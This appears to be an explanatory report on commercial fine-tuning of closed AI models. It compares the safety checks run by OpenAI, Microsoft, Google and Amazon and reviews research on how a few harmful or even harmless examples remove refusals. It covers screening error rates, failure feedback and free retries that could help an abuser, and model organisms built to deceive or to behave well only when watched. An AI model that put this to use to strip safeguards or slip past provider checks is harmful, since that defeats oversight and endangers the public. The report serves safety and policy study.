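# Fine-tuning access to closed AI models: how to permit research and resist misuse

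## What is a fine-tuning interface?

A fine-tuning interface is a service that lets a customer fine-tune an AI model on the provider's computers. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. The customer sends in data and can then use the changed model, but never receives a copy of it. Most uses are ordinary, such as the classification, translation and fixed-format output listed in OpenAI's *Model optimization*.

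Two customers might upload identical files to the same fine-tuning service for different reasons. Suppose each file contains a few hundred questions that the model normally refuses, paired with answers that comply. The first customer is a safety researcher who wants to make a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a flaw so that people can study it, and to test whether an audit would detect the flaw. The second customer wants the dangerous answers. If the provider accepts both files, it has sold the second customer a model that no longer refuses. If it rejects both, the researcher has to drop the experiment or run it on another model that anyone can download.

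Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because those refusals also come from training. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into a prediction of the next piece of text. Developers first set the weights by training the model on vast amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline dangerous ones. This later training makes refusals likely, but no separate mechanism in the model blocks dangerous knowledge, so more training can make refusals unlikely again. Providers also run filters, which are separate programs that examine prompts and answers. The safety training and the filters together are the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can undo the safety training but doesn't change the filters, provided that they stay switched on for customers' models.

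A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets others use it only through an interface. Anyone can download and train the weights of an open-weight model. Many companies offer both kinds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), Google kept the weights of its frontier models, sold fine-tuning of several Gemini models and released the weights of its smaller Gemma family, while Meta released the weights of its frontier model, Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI also sold fine-tuning, but in May 2026 it told developers that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Its remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's documentation still describes in detail how a fine-tuning service works.

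### What the model learns from

Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to the company's cloud service, has a sample file for a chatbot that is factual but sarcastic. One item asks who wrote *The Odyssey*, and the answer to be learned is "Oh, just some poet named Homer. Nothing special, really." Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which in its standard form is

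$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th piece of the desired answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before that piece, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss falls as the model gives the desired answer a higher probability. With enough items, the customer hopes, the sarcasm will carry over to questions that are not in the file. The researcher and the abuser are hoping for the same thing from theirs.

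In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and the service adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model must say whether a fictional company has a dedicated security team (yes, no or needs review) and briefly explain its verdict. Half the score depends on an exact match with the right verdict, and the other half is a second model's rating of the explanation, between 0 and 1. An answer with the right verdict and an explanation rated 0.75 earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, and one with the wrong verdict and an explanation rated 0.25 earns 0.125.

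The item in the file contains a reference answer, but only the grader uses it; the model is never trained to reproduce it. What the model learns therefore depends on the grader as much as on the data, so a provider has to read both to know what a customer is training for. OpenAI warns that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way, because there is no success to reinforce.

### LoRA and checkpoints

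Retraining and storing every weight of a large model for every customer would be very expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them, and Microsoft's service works this way. A layer of the original model multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W$. *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant of the method, sets out the standard version, which in simpler letters is

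$$y = Wx + BAx$$

$W$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $k$ or $d$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ usually starts at zero, the tuned model at first behaves exactly like the original. If $k$ and $d$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or 256 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that it cut the number of weights to train by a factor of up to 10,000 on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

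A small add-on can make large changes to a model. The *LoRA primer* from Thinking Machines, a company that rents out training as a service, reports that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. LoRA saves memory and money, but it does not particularly protect the model's safeguards.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. In supervised jobs, OpenAI's service saves one after every epoch (a full pass through the data) and keeps the last three. In reinforcement jobs, it keeps the three that score best on a validation set, a separate batch of prompts. Customers want checkpoints because a model can improve at first and then start memorising the training data. Each checkpoint is another working model that the provider needs to check, since a customer can query it or, on Microsoft's service, train it further in a new job.

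### One job, from upload to first query

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a small job from start to finish. The training file has ten lines, the minimum the service accepts. Each line pairs a question about the weather in a different American city with the right answer, a correctly formatted request to a weather tool. The customer uploads the file, receives an identifier for it, and creates a job by naming the file, the model to start from and the training method. The customer can change a few settings, such as the number of epochs, the number of examples per step and the size of each step. In a reinforcement job, the customer also supplies the grader.

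OpenAI automatically screens the training data when the job starts, not when the file is uploaded. Microsoft's guide also describes a check at upload, but of format and file size. Training then runs on the provider's machines for minutes or hours. The sample job in OpenAI's guide runs for ten epochs and finishes about fifteen minutes after it is created. During training, the customer can watch the loss or the average reward and can pause the job, which produces a checkpoint. Both companies run a safety evaluation on that checkpoint before the customer may use it. OpenAI also tests the finished model and blocks it if it fails. If the job succeeds, the customer gets a model name beginning with "ft:" and can start sending queries. Microsoft makes deployment a separate step with its own permission, so an employee who is allowed to train a model might not be allowed to deploy it.

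A provider can intervene at any of these stages, and before the first of them, when it decides who may open an account. Vetted access means giving access only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Data screening means checking the training data before training starts. Its simplest form is pointwise detection, which judges each example separately. The same term covers judging a tuned model's answers one at a time. Training-run monitoring means watching the model or its updates during training. Post-tuning evaluation tests the finished model before its owner may use it. The provider may use a fixed list of questions or leave the evaluation to an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates the model with tools and gives it a risk score. Once the model is in use, filters can still examine each prompt and answer. The provider can also switch the model off,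 but only because the weights never left its computers.

### From sampling to holding the weights

Fine-tuning through an interface falls somewhere in the middle of the range of access that developers can give outsiders to a model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts what outsiders can do with a model into sampling answers from it, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and learning how the developer made it. Within fine-tuning, the paper distinguishes supervised training, reinforcement learning, and training with a custom loss function, where the customer decides what counts as an error.

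| Form of access | What the customer controls | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers | Prompts, sometimes sampling settings | The weights and all training |
| Managed fine-tuning | Data, a few settings, the grader in reinforcement jobs, the choice among saved checkpoints | The loss function, the training loop, the weights, the decision to release |
| Programmable training | Data, loss function, training loop, when to save a checkpoint | The computers, and the weights if the model is closed |
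| Any process, but no copying | All of the above, plus reading and changing internals | The only copy of the weights |
| Holding the weights | Everything | Nothing |

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* is a commercial example of the third row. The customer writes the training loop, the program that decides what the model sees at each step and when its weights change, and the service runs the computation. But Tinker works on open-weight models, so there are no secret weights to protect, and customers can download the weights they have trained. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the fourth row "de facto white-box" access, in which the user can run arbitrary processes on the system indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

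The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing. Black-box access allows only queries, white-box access exposes everything, and grey-box access is anything in between. Writers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs. Casper and colleagues list it among the techniques that need white-box or de facto white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box. Their classification fits the managed services better, since customers see a training result and some summary numbers but not the gradients, the values used to adjust each weight.

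The table also makes the range of access look more strictly ordered than it is. A helpful-only model is a version of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and Charnock and colleagues count queries to one as black-box access. An evaluator with such a model can see what the system would do without refusals, and needs no training rights. That access may be considerably more dangerous than permission to fine-tune on screened data. For a related reason, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, object to treating access as a single spectrum. They ask instead which part of a model a developer shares, with what permissions, and with which group. Vetted access addresses the last of these. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) had already suggested that an interface could give deeper access to approved researchers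 who agree not to share what others would need to reproduce the model.

### Two kinds of error

Any check that flags jobs can miss harmful ones or flag harmless ones. Its detection rate is the share of harmful jobs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs it flags. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless jobs and 20 harmful ones in a month, and its check has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The check catches 18 of the harmful jobs and misses 2, but it also stops 100 harmless jobs. Although both rates sound good, only about 15% of the 118 flagged jobs are harmful, because harmful jobs are so rare.

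A stricter threshold for raising a flag reduces false alarms but misses more harmful jobs. If it cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 50%, the screen stops 10 innocent customers and 10 harmful jobs, and 10 harmful jobs go through. Which setting is better depends on how bad one missed job is and on what happens after a flag. A short human review burdens an innocent customer far less than a closed account does. The detection rate also applies to each job, not each person, so someone who could try five times against the 90% screen, with an independent chance each time, would get at least one job through with a probability of about 41%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a provider that links them to one customer can do much better.

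These rates also assume that someone has sorted the jobs into harmful and harmless. A flag on the job from the researcher with the model organism is a correct detection if jobs are sorted by what they do to the model, but a false positive if they are sorted by what the user intends.

### Accident and intent

Harmful fine-tuning usually means fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards, whether or not the customer intends it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, became less safe after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety declined more for some categories of harm than for others, and badly chosen training settings could also lead to unintended breaches. Both models are old now, but *Safety Offset Learning*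 (2026) reports that harmless data can still weaken a model's safeguards.

A provider has good reason to treat accidental and deliberate loss of refusals differently. A bank whose customer-service model has accidentally lost some of its refusals would presumably want to know and would accept a repaired version. Because the bank has no motive to hide anything, even a simple test of the finished model has a fair chance of finding the problem. Someone who set out to remove the refusals will look for whatever the test misses. When a model fails OpenAI's final check, the customer receives a message naming the categories in which it failed. This helps the bank fix its model, but it also shows an abuser what the check detected.

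## What do today's fine-tuning services check?

In 2026, the large providers that let customers fine-tune closed models were OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft publish the kinds of harm they test for. Google and Amazon document their training methods in detail but barely describe their safety checks.

### OpenAI: thirteen tests of the finished model

When a fine-tuning job ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories. Three cover hate, hate with threats, and harassment with threats. Two cover sexual content, one of them specifically sexual content involving minors. Two cover instructions for self-harm and stated intent to self-harm. The other six are violence, support for prohibited ideologies, sensitive data, highly sensitive data, advice on illicit acts, and any other advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Some definitions are more useful than others, since OpenAI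 illustrates "illicit" with the example "how to shoplift" but defines "sensitive" only as sensitive data that violates its policies.

OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each category and blocks a model from deployment if too many test examples in any one category fail. It doesn't publish the thresholds or the number of examples. Suppose each category has 100 examples and allows five failures. A model that fails six examples on violence and none elsewhere is blocked, while a model that fails four in each of the 13 categories, 52 in total, passes. The rule is therefore better at catching a model that has become much worse in one category than one that has become slightly worse in all of them.

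Every added category also gives a harmless model another chance to fail. If such a model had a 1% chance of failing each category, and the categories were independent, it would fail at least one category about 12% of the time on a test with 13 categories, and about 4% of the time on a test with four. The real difference is probably smaller, because the categories overlap (a model that produces threatening hate also produces hate). Still, a provider that wants to test for more kinds of harm has to accept more false alarms, loosen its thresholds or pay for more test examples.

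OpenAI treats a failed test as a mistake for the customer to fix. It advises customers to look up which categories failed, add training data for them, and consult the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations, since a model can pass all 13 tests and still be unsuitable for a particular job.

### Microsoft: the same four categories, twice

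Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud and runs its own checks. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one check before training and one after, both covering violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm.

Microsoft's system first checks the training data and fails the job if any harmful content is above a set level of severity. It then simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often the answers are harmful. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Taken literally, the two standards differ, because one severe item may be enough to fail a training file, while a tuned model can give some harmful answers and still pass.

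Customers cannot change either threshold. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, lets customers configure content filters for the models they use, but those settings do not affect the evaluation, so customers cannot make it easier to pass by loosening a filter. The drawback is that a publisher of crime novels faces the same limit on violence as every other customer.

A customer whose data fails gets a message that lists the categories and ends "Please fix the data and try again." Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, so someone looking for a file that passes gets feedback and free attempts. This matters less if Microsoft connects one customer's attempts with each other. The evaluations run in a private workspace, Microsoft keeps no copy of the training data for them, and the service logs only whether the model was deployable. These are good privacy protections, but the logged result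 would be little help to an investigator comparing a customer's fifth file with the first. Microsoft may keep other records of an account's activity.

Microsoft names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 in its description of these checks. It has since added reinforcement fine-tuning of newer models. Screening the prompts for violent or hateful text would not show what the grader rewards.

### Google and Amazon: methods without published checks

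Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning and preference tuning for Gemini, Google's family of closed models. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In a reinforcement job, the customer can combine up to 16 reward functions, each scoring an answer between −1 and 1. A function can check for an exact match, use a Gemini model to apply a marking scheme, or run the customer's Python code in an isolated environment. It can also send the answers to the customer's own program on Cloud Run, Google's hosting service. In that case, the job's settings contain only an address for the program, so Google would have to examine the program or test the resulting model to learn what the customer is rewarding.

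Customers can also tune a model again after the first job. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* explains how to start from a tuned model or one of its checkpoints, and the overview of methods suggests following supervised training with reinforcement. To measure the combined effect, a provider would need to test the model after each round.

Google's tuning guides don't describe any safety screening of the data or the finished model. They describe an automatic evaluation during tuning, but Google Cloud presents it as an optional tool that the customer configures and pays for, to see whether tuning has worked. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that Google had safety mitigations in place, but the page it linked to is about safety settings in the Gemini interface, not tuning.

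Google may well have checks that it doesn't publish. Any screening of the training data would have to be largely automatic, because in late 2025 Google accepted up to 10 million text examples in one job. Google also monitors the use of its models for abuse. In November 2026 it began letting businesses label requests with an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. Outsiders can't tell from any of this which tuned models Google would refuse to serve.

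Amazon sells fine-tuning through Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, AWS. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, several of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku. The document mentioned no safety check. The Future of Life Institute reported mitigations here too, but again didn't describe them.

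Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models. When Amazon made tuning of it generally available in November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning any Claude model. Barring a private arrangement, customers can no longer tune any Claude model through Bedrock. Amazon does not accept new fine-tuning jobs on models it has marked as "Legacy", and according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Haiku received that status on March 10, 2026 in Oregon, the only region where customers could tune it. The July list therefore still included a model that had been closed to new jobs for four months. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model stopped working in Oregon on September 10 and was due to stop working in Canada, the last region, on November 27.

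The same rule has shortened the rest of Amazon's list. By the end of September, all the Llama models on it and Nova Canvas, an image generator, had become Legacy or shut down, leaving the other Nova models and Titan. For reinforcement fine-tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Even a strict check on the open-weight models would have a limited effect, since anyone Amazon turned away could download the weights and train them elsewhere.

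The table compares the four services for closed models as of early December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models open to new jobs | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for existing customers; GPT-5 with approval | Gemini models up to 3.8 Flash | Nova and Titan models |
| Methods | Supervised, preference | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Supervised; reinforcement for Nova 2 Lite |
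| Data check | Automatic, when the job starts | Four categories, fixed severity limit | None described in the tuning guides | None described in the tuning guide |
| Model check | 13 categories, a threshold for each | Four categories, fixed thresholds | None described in the tuning guides | None described in the tuning guide |
| What a customer learns after a failure | The failed categories | The failed categories | Not described | Not described |
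| Do the weights leave? | No | No | No | No |

### Harms outside the published categories

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft lists biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyber-attacks as a category, though broader categories could cover some of this. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are advice on an illicit act, and OpenAI's private test questions may cover such instructions. Microsoft's four categories don't include illicit advice, so a question about weapons would presumably have to count as violence, but a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus need not contain any violent language.

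The published tests check what a model will write, so they can also miss improvements in skills that have both good and bad uses. Fine-tuning could make a model much better at finding flaws in software without changing its answers to questions about hate, self-harm and shoplifting. A test for that would have to measure ability before and after training, and someone would have to decide how much improvement is too much, given that many customers who want that ability are defenders.

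For cyber security, some companies offer vetted customers ready-made models with fewer restrictions. In September 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program became available in preview on Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe it as lifting the default restrictions on several Claude models for verified organisations doing defensive work. Google also offers approved defenders more permissive versions of its Gemini 4 models. In both cases, the developer decides how the model changes and the customer has to show who they are. With fine-tuning, the customer decides how the model should change, and under the published checks the provider examines the data and the resulting model without asking about the customer's purpose.

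The categories also leave out most of what alignment researchers train into model organisms, such as lying about a goal or behaving well only when someone seems to be watching. A researcher could probably build a model that deceives its user without mentioning violence, sex or self-harm, and might pass every published test. The researcher from the opening example, whose file consists of dangerous questions with compliant answers, would have more trouble. Neither result would depend on whether the research was worthwhile or the laboratory was secure.

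### The end of OpenAI's self-serve platform

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. From July 2, it also excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

OpenAI says that existing tuned models will keep working until it retires the models they are based on, which gives most customers little extra time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will all shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their tuned versions. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the tuned model for about eight days.

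OpenAI has already switched off other tuned models. On October 23, 2026, it switched off a group of older models that included GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported that their tuned versions were switched off too. In May, developers in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* had noted that o4-mini was the only model OpenAI still offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, so its removal ended reinforcement fine-tuning more than two months before the fine-tuning service's official closing date.

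OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to keep a model running after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity through its sales team. It does not promise this for tuned models specifically, and a small research group may not be able to afford it. Everyone else loses the tuned model, because they never held the weights. They can use the same training file to tune a different base model, but that is a new experiment, and nobody can later test the old model organism with a better audit.

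*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes OpenAI's email to developers explaining the decision. OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention misuse, and the deprecations page doesn't give safety as the reason. Developers on the forum guessed at other motives, such as saving money or a shortage of computing power. Safety may have played some part, but there is no published evidence for it.

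OpenAI's explanation is plausible for the ordinary customer who wanted answers in a fixed format. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools. Voss thinks the market has split between a few companies with their own specialist teams, which are training models more than ever, and everyone else, who are working on the prompts and tools around a model. Neither account fits safety research very well, because someone studying how training changes a model cannot replace the training with a better prompt.

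### What Microsoft still offers

Microsoft is keeping some of the same models available for fine-tuning for longer. In February 2026, it announced that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Newcomers had until March 31 to become fine-tuning customers. Training was to remain available until at least the end of September, a date Microsoft later postponed by about six months. The table compares Microsoft's schedule, as of June 2026, with OpenAI's.

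| Base model | Tuned versions stop at OpenAI | Training stops at Microsoft, for existing customers | Tuned versions stop at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 | No earlier than April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 | No earlier than April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | October 23, 2026 | No earlier than April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
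| o4-mini | October 23, 2026 | No earlier than April 16, 2027 | October 16, 2027 |

For anyone who is not an existing customer, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model. Under the June schedule, this happened to all of these models in the first half of October 2026 or a day or two later. OpenAI's customers cannot transfer a tuned model to Microsoft. They would have to upload their data and train again, which they can do only if they already count as Microsoft customers. For access to ageing base models, Microsoft decides who counts as an existing customer separately for each subscription. A subscription qualifies if it has deployed that version of the model before, and a new subscription in the same organisation does not qualify automatically.

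Both companies are therefore selecting users by their past activity. This is a sensible way to wind down a product because it spares the people who depend on it, but it is a poor substitute for vetted access. It shuts out a university group that starts a safety project in December 2026, however good its security, while a customer with an active account and bad intentions can stay until the service ends, subject to the usual checks.

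Microsoft requires approval in one case, reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which it moved in May 2026 from preview to what it calls gated general availability. Microsoft (2026) says that customers must request access, and that those it admits get the support and guarantees they would expect for a commercial product. The announcement doesn't set out the conditions for approval, so an academic group could not tell from it whether a study of harmful behaviour would qualify.

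### Can the public tune a frontier model?

A year ago, at least Google let customers fine-tune its frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of November 2025 treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's frontier model and listed it among the models that customers could tune. OpenAI and Anthropic were already more restrictive. OpenAI let customers tune GPT-4.1 when its frontier model was GPT-5, and Anthropic let them tune Claude 3 Haiku when its frontier model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

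By early December 2026, none of the three companies publicly offered fine-tuning for its frontier models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, several generations before OpenAI's current GPT-6 models, and according to Sawers, OpenAI has confirmed it will not add new models during the wind-down. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is sold through Google's cloud, but no published offer includes tuning it. Google released three Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between November 10 and 18, and the long feature lists in Google Cloud's announcements do not include fine-tuning.

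Google, however, made supervised fine-tuning generally available on November 20 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model it had released on September 2. This appears to be the most recent closed model from the three companies that a customer can tune without special approval. The eleven-week delay suggests that Google may simply open its models to tuning some time after release, in which case Gemini 4 could follow, though Google has not announced that it will.

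The newest OpenAI model that Microsoft offers for fine-tuning is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 on its own platform on December 11, 2026. Researchers who need to train a newer model and cannot use Gemini can only make private arrangements or use open-weight models, which they can train on their own machines or through a service such as Tinker.

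## How does fine-tuning weaken a model's safeguards?

Most discussions of this question start with an October 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Researchers from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

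The researchers tried three kinds of training data: harmful requests paired with compliant answers, ten examples with no harmful content that encouraged the model to put obedience first, and the ordinary instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly. The table gives the harmfulness rates before and after training.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
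| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples encouraging obedience (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama on them took only five weight updates. The starting rates differ between rows because each data set came with its own standing instructions, which affect how often the model refuses.

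The harmless data did less damage, and the damage varied by subject. In both models, refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. The researchers suggest that safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, or that the cause lies in the text the models first learned from.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's checks stopped none of the deliberately harmful fine-tuning jobs in 2023, and that later researchers also got harmful models past commercial checks.

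### What the training removes

Fine-tuning mostly removes a model's guardrails and exposes behaviour it was already capable of, according to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford policy brief on the 2023 experiments. The tuned models answered requests for bomb-making instructions and malware code even though the researchers had never trained them on those tasks. Ten fine-tuning examples cannot teach a model much about either subject. On this view, safety training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place.

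Several later experiments support this. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on harmless data until they answered most harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. The researchers also decoded the model's internal state at each layer to see which words were becoming more likely. After the harmless training, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher.

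*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that as a model wrote a harmful answer, its internal state separated harmful from harmless text more and more clearly. The model kept writing even though its internal state still indicated that the text was harmful.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared ordinary models with pruned copies, which lacked weights that the paper links to harmful answers, after training both on Dolly. The pruned copy's harmfulness score was 88% lower than the ordinary model's for Llama 3.1 8B, 59% lower for Qwen2.5 14B and 32% lower for Qwen2.5 32B. Training on Dolly therefore seems to have reactivated a mechanism for harmful answers that safety training had left in the model, although the smaller effect in the largest model suggests that these weights do not fully explain the harmfulness.

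Fine-tuning does more than remove guardrails in at least one important case, emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. When fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing requests, though, there is fairly strong evidence that the model's knowledge survives.

### The first words of an answer

A more specific explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that a model writes one at a time.) When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the same 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

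The researchers then tested the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training. When they began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The rate for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn from ordinary writing that a text that begins with an apology and a refusal rarely continues with instructions. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making those few opening words likely.

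To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$D_t = \sum_w p_{\text{safe}}(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $w$ runs over every possible next token, $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the harmful answer so far. $D_t$ is zero if the two models make identical predictions at position $t$. In both Llama-2 and Gemma it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

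Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods encourage this. People who write example answers don't normally start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so the training rarely penalises what would follow one.

The same pattern explains why harmful examples work so fast. The loss is the sum of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the desired answer, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token. Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and a typical later token a probability of 0.5. The first token adds about 6.9 to the loss and the later one about 0.7, so training has the most to correct at the opening, where the refusal is. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, they found that the loss and gradients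 were largest at the first few tokens and that the model's predictions changed most there. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four updates and 87.9% after six.

The argument applies less directly to harmless data. The model is already likely to begin its answer to a harmless question helpfully, so there is no large loss at the first token to correct. For its safeguards to weaken, the model has to carry over a general readiness to help from harmless requests to harmful ones, and the loss calculation does not explain why it would.

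One proposed explanation is that a few unusual examples in a harmless file change the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training, using two published ways of ranking them. The results show that unusual examples can make things worse, but a file without them can still do serious damage. On the standard Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful-answer rate was 76.2% after training on random examples and 52.7% or 66.7% after training on the least conflicting ones, depending on the ranking. In one of the six comparisons, on a version with extra safety training, the least conflicting examples did more damage than random ones.

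Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the last layers connect recognizing harm to refusing, and that this connection is easily disturbed. They measured how sensitive the model's answers were to small changes in its weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals in one part of the last layer, but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the last layer's state from the original model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but a model computes its next token almost directly from that state, so copying it was bound to restore most of the preference. Starting the tuned model's answers with an apology also cut harmful answers sharply, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one case. They took this as a sign that the model's knowledge of safety had survived, but the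 2024 experiment found the same effect in models that never had safety training.

The claim that the first words matter is therefore well supported for harmful training data, though mostly on two older model families. For harmless data, it is plausible but unsettled. Safety training can also affect more than the first words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with the standard method. The models also resisted better when given the beginning of a harmful answer, although this is easier to resist than retraining of the weights.

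### Has the effect shrunk in newer models?

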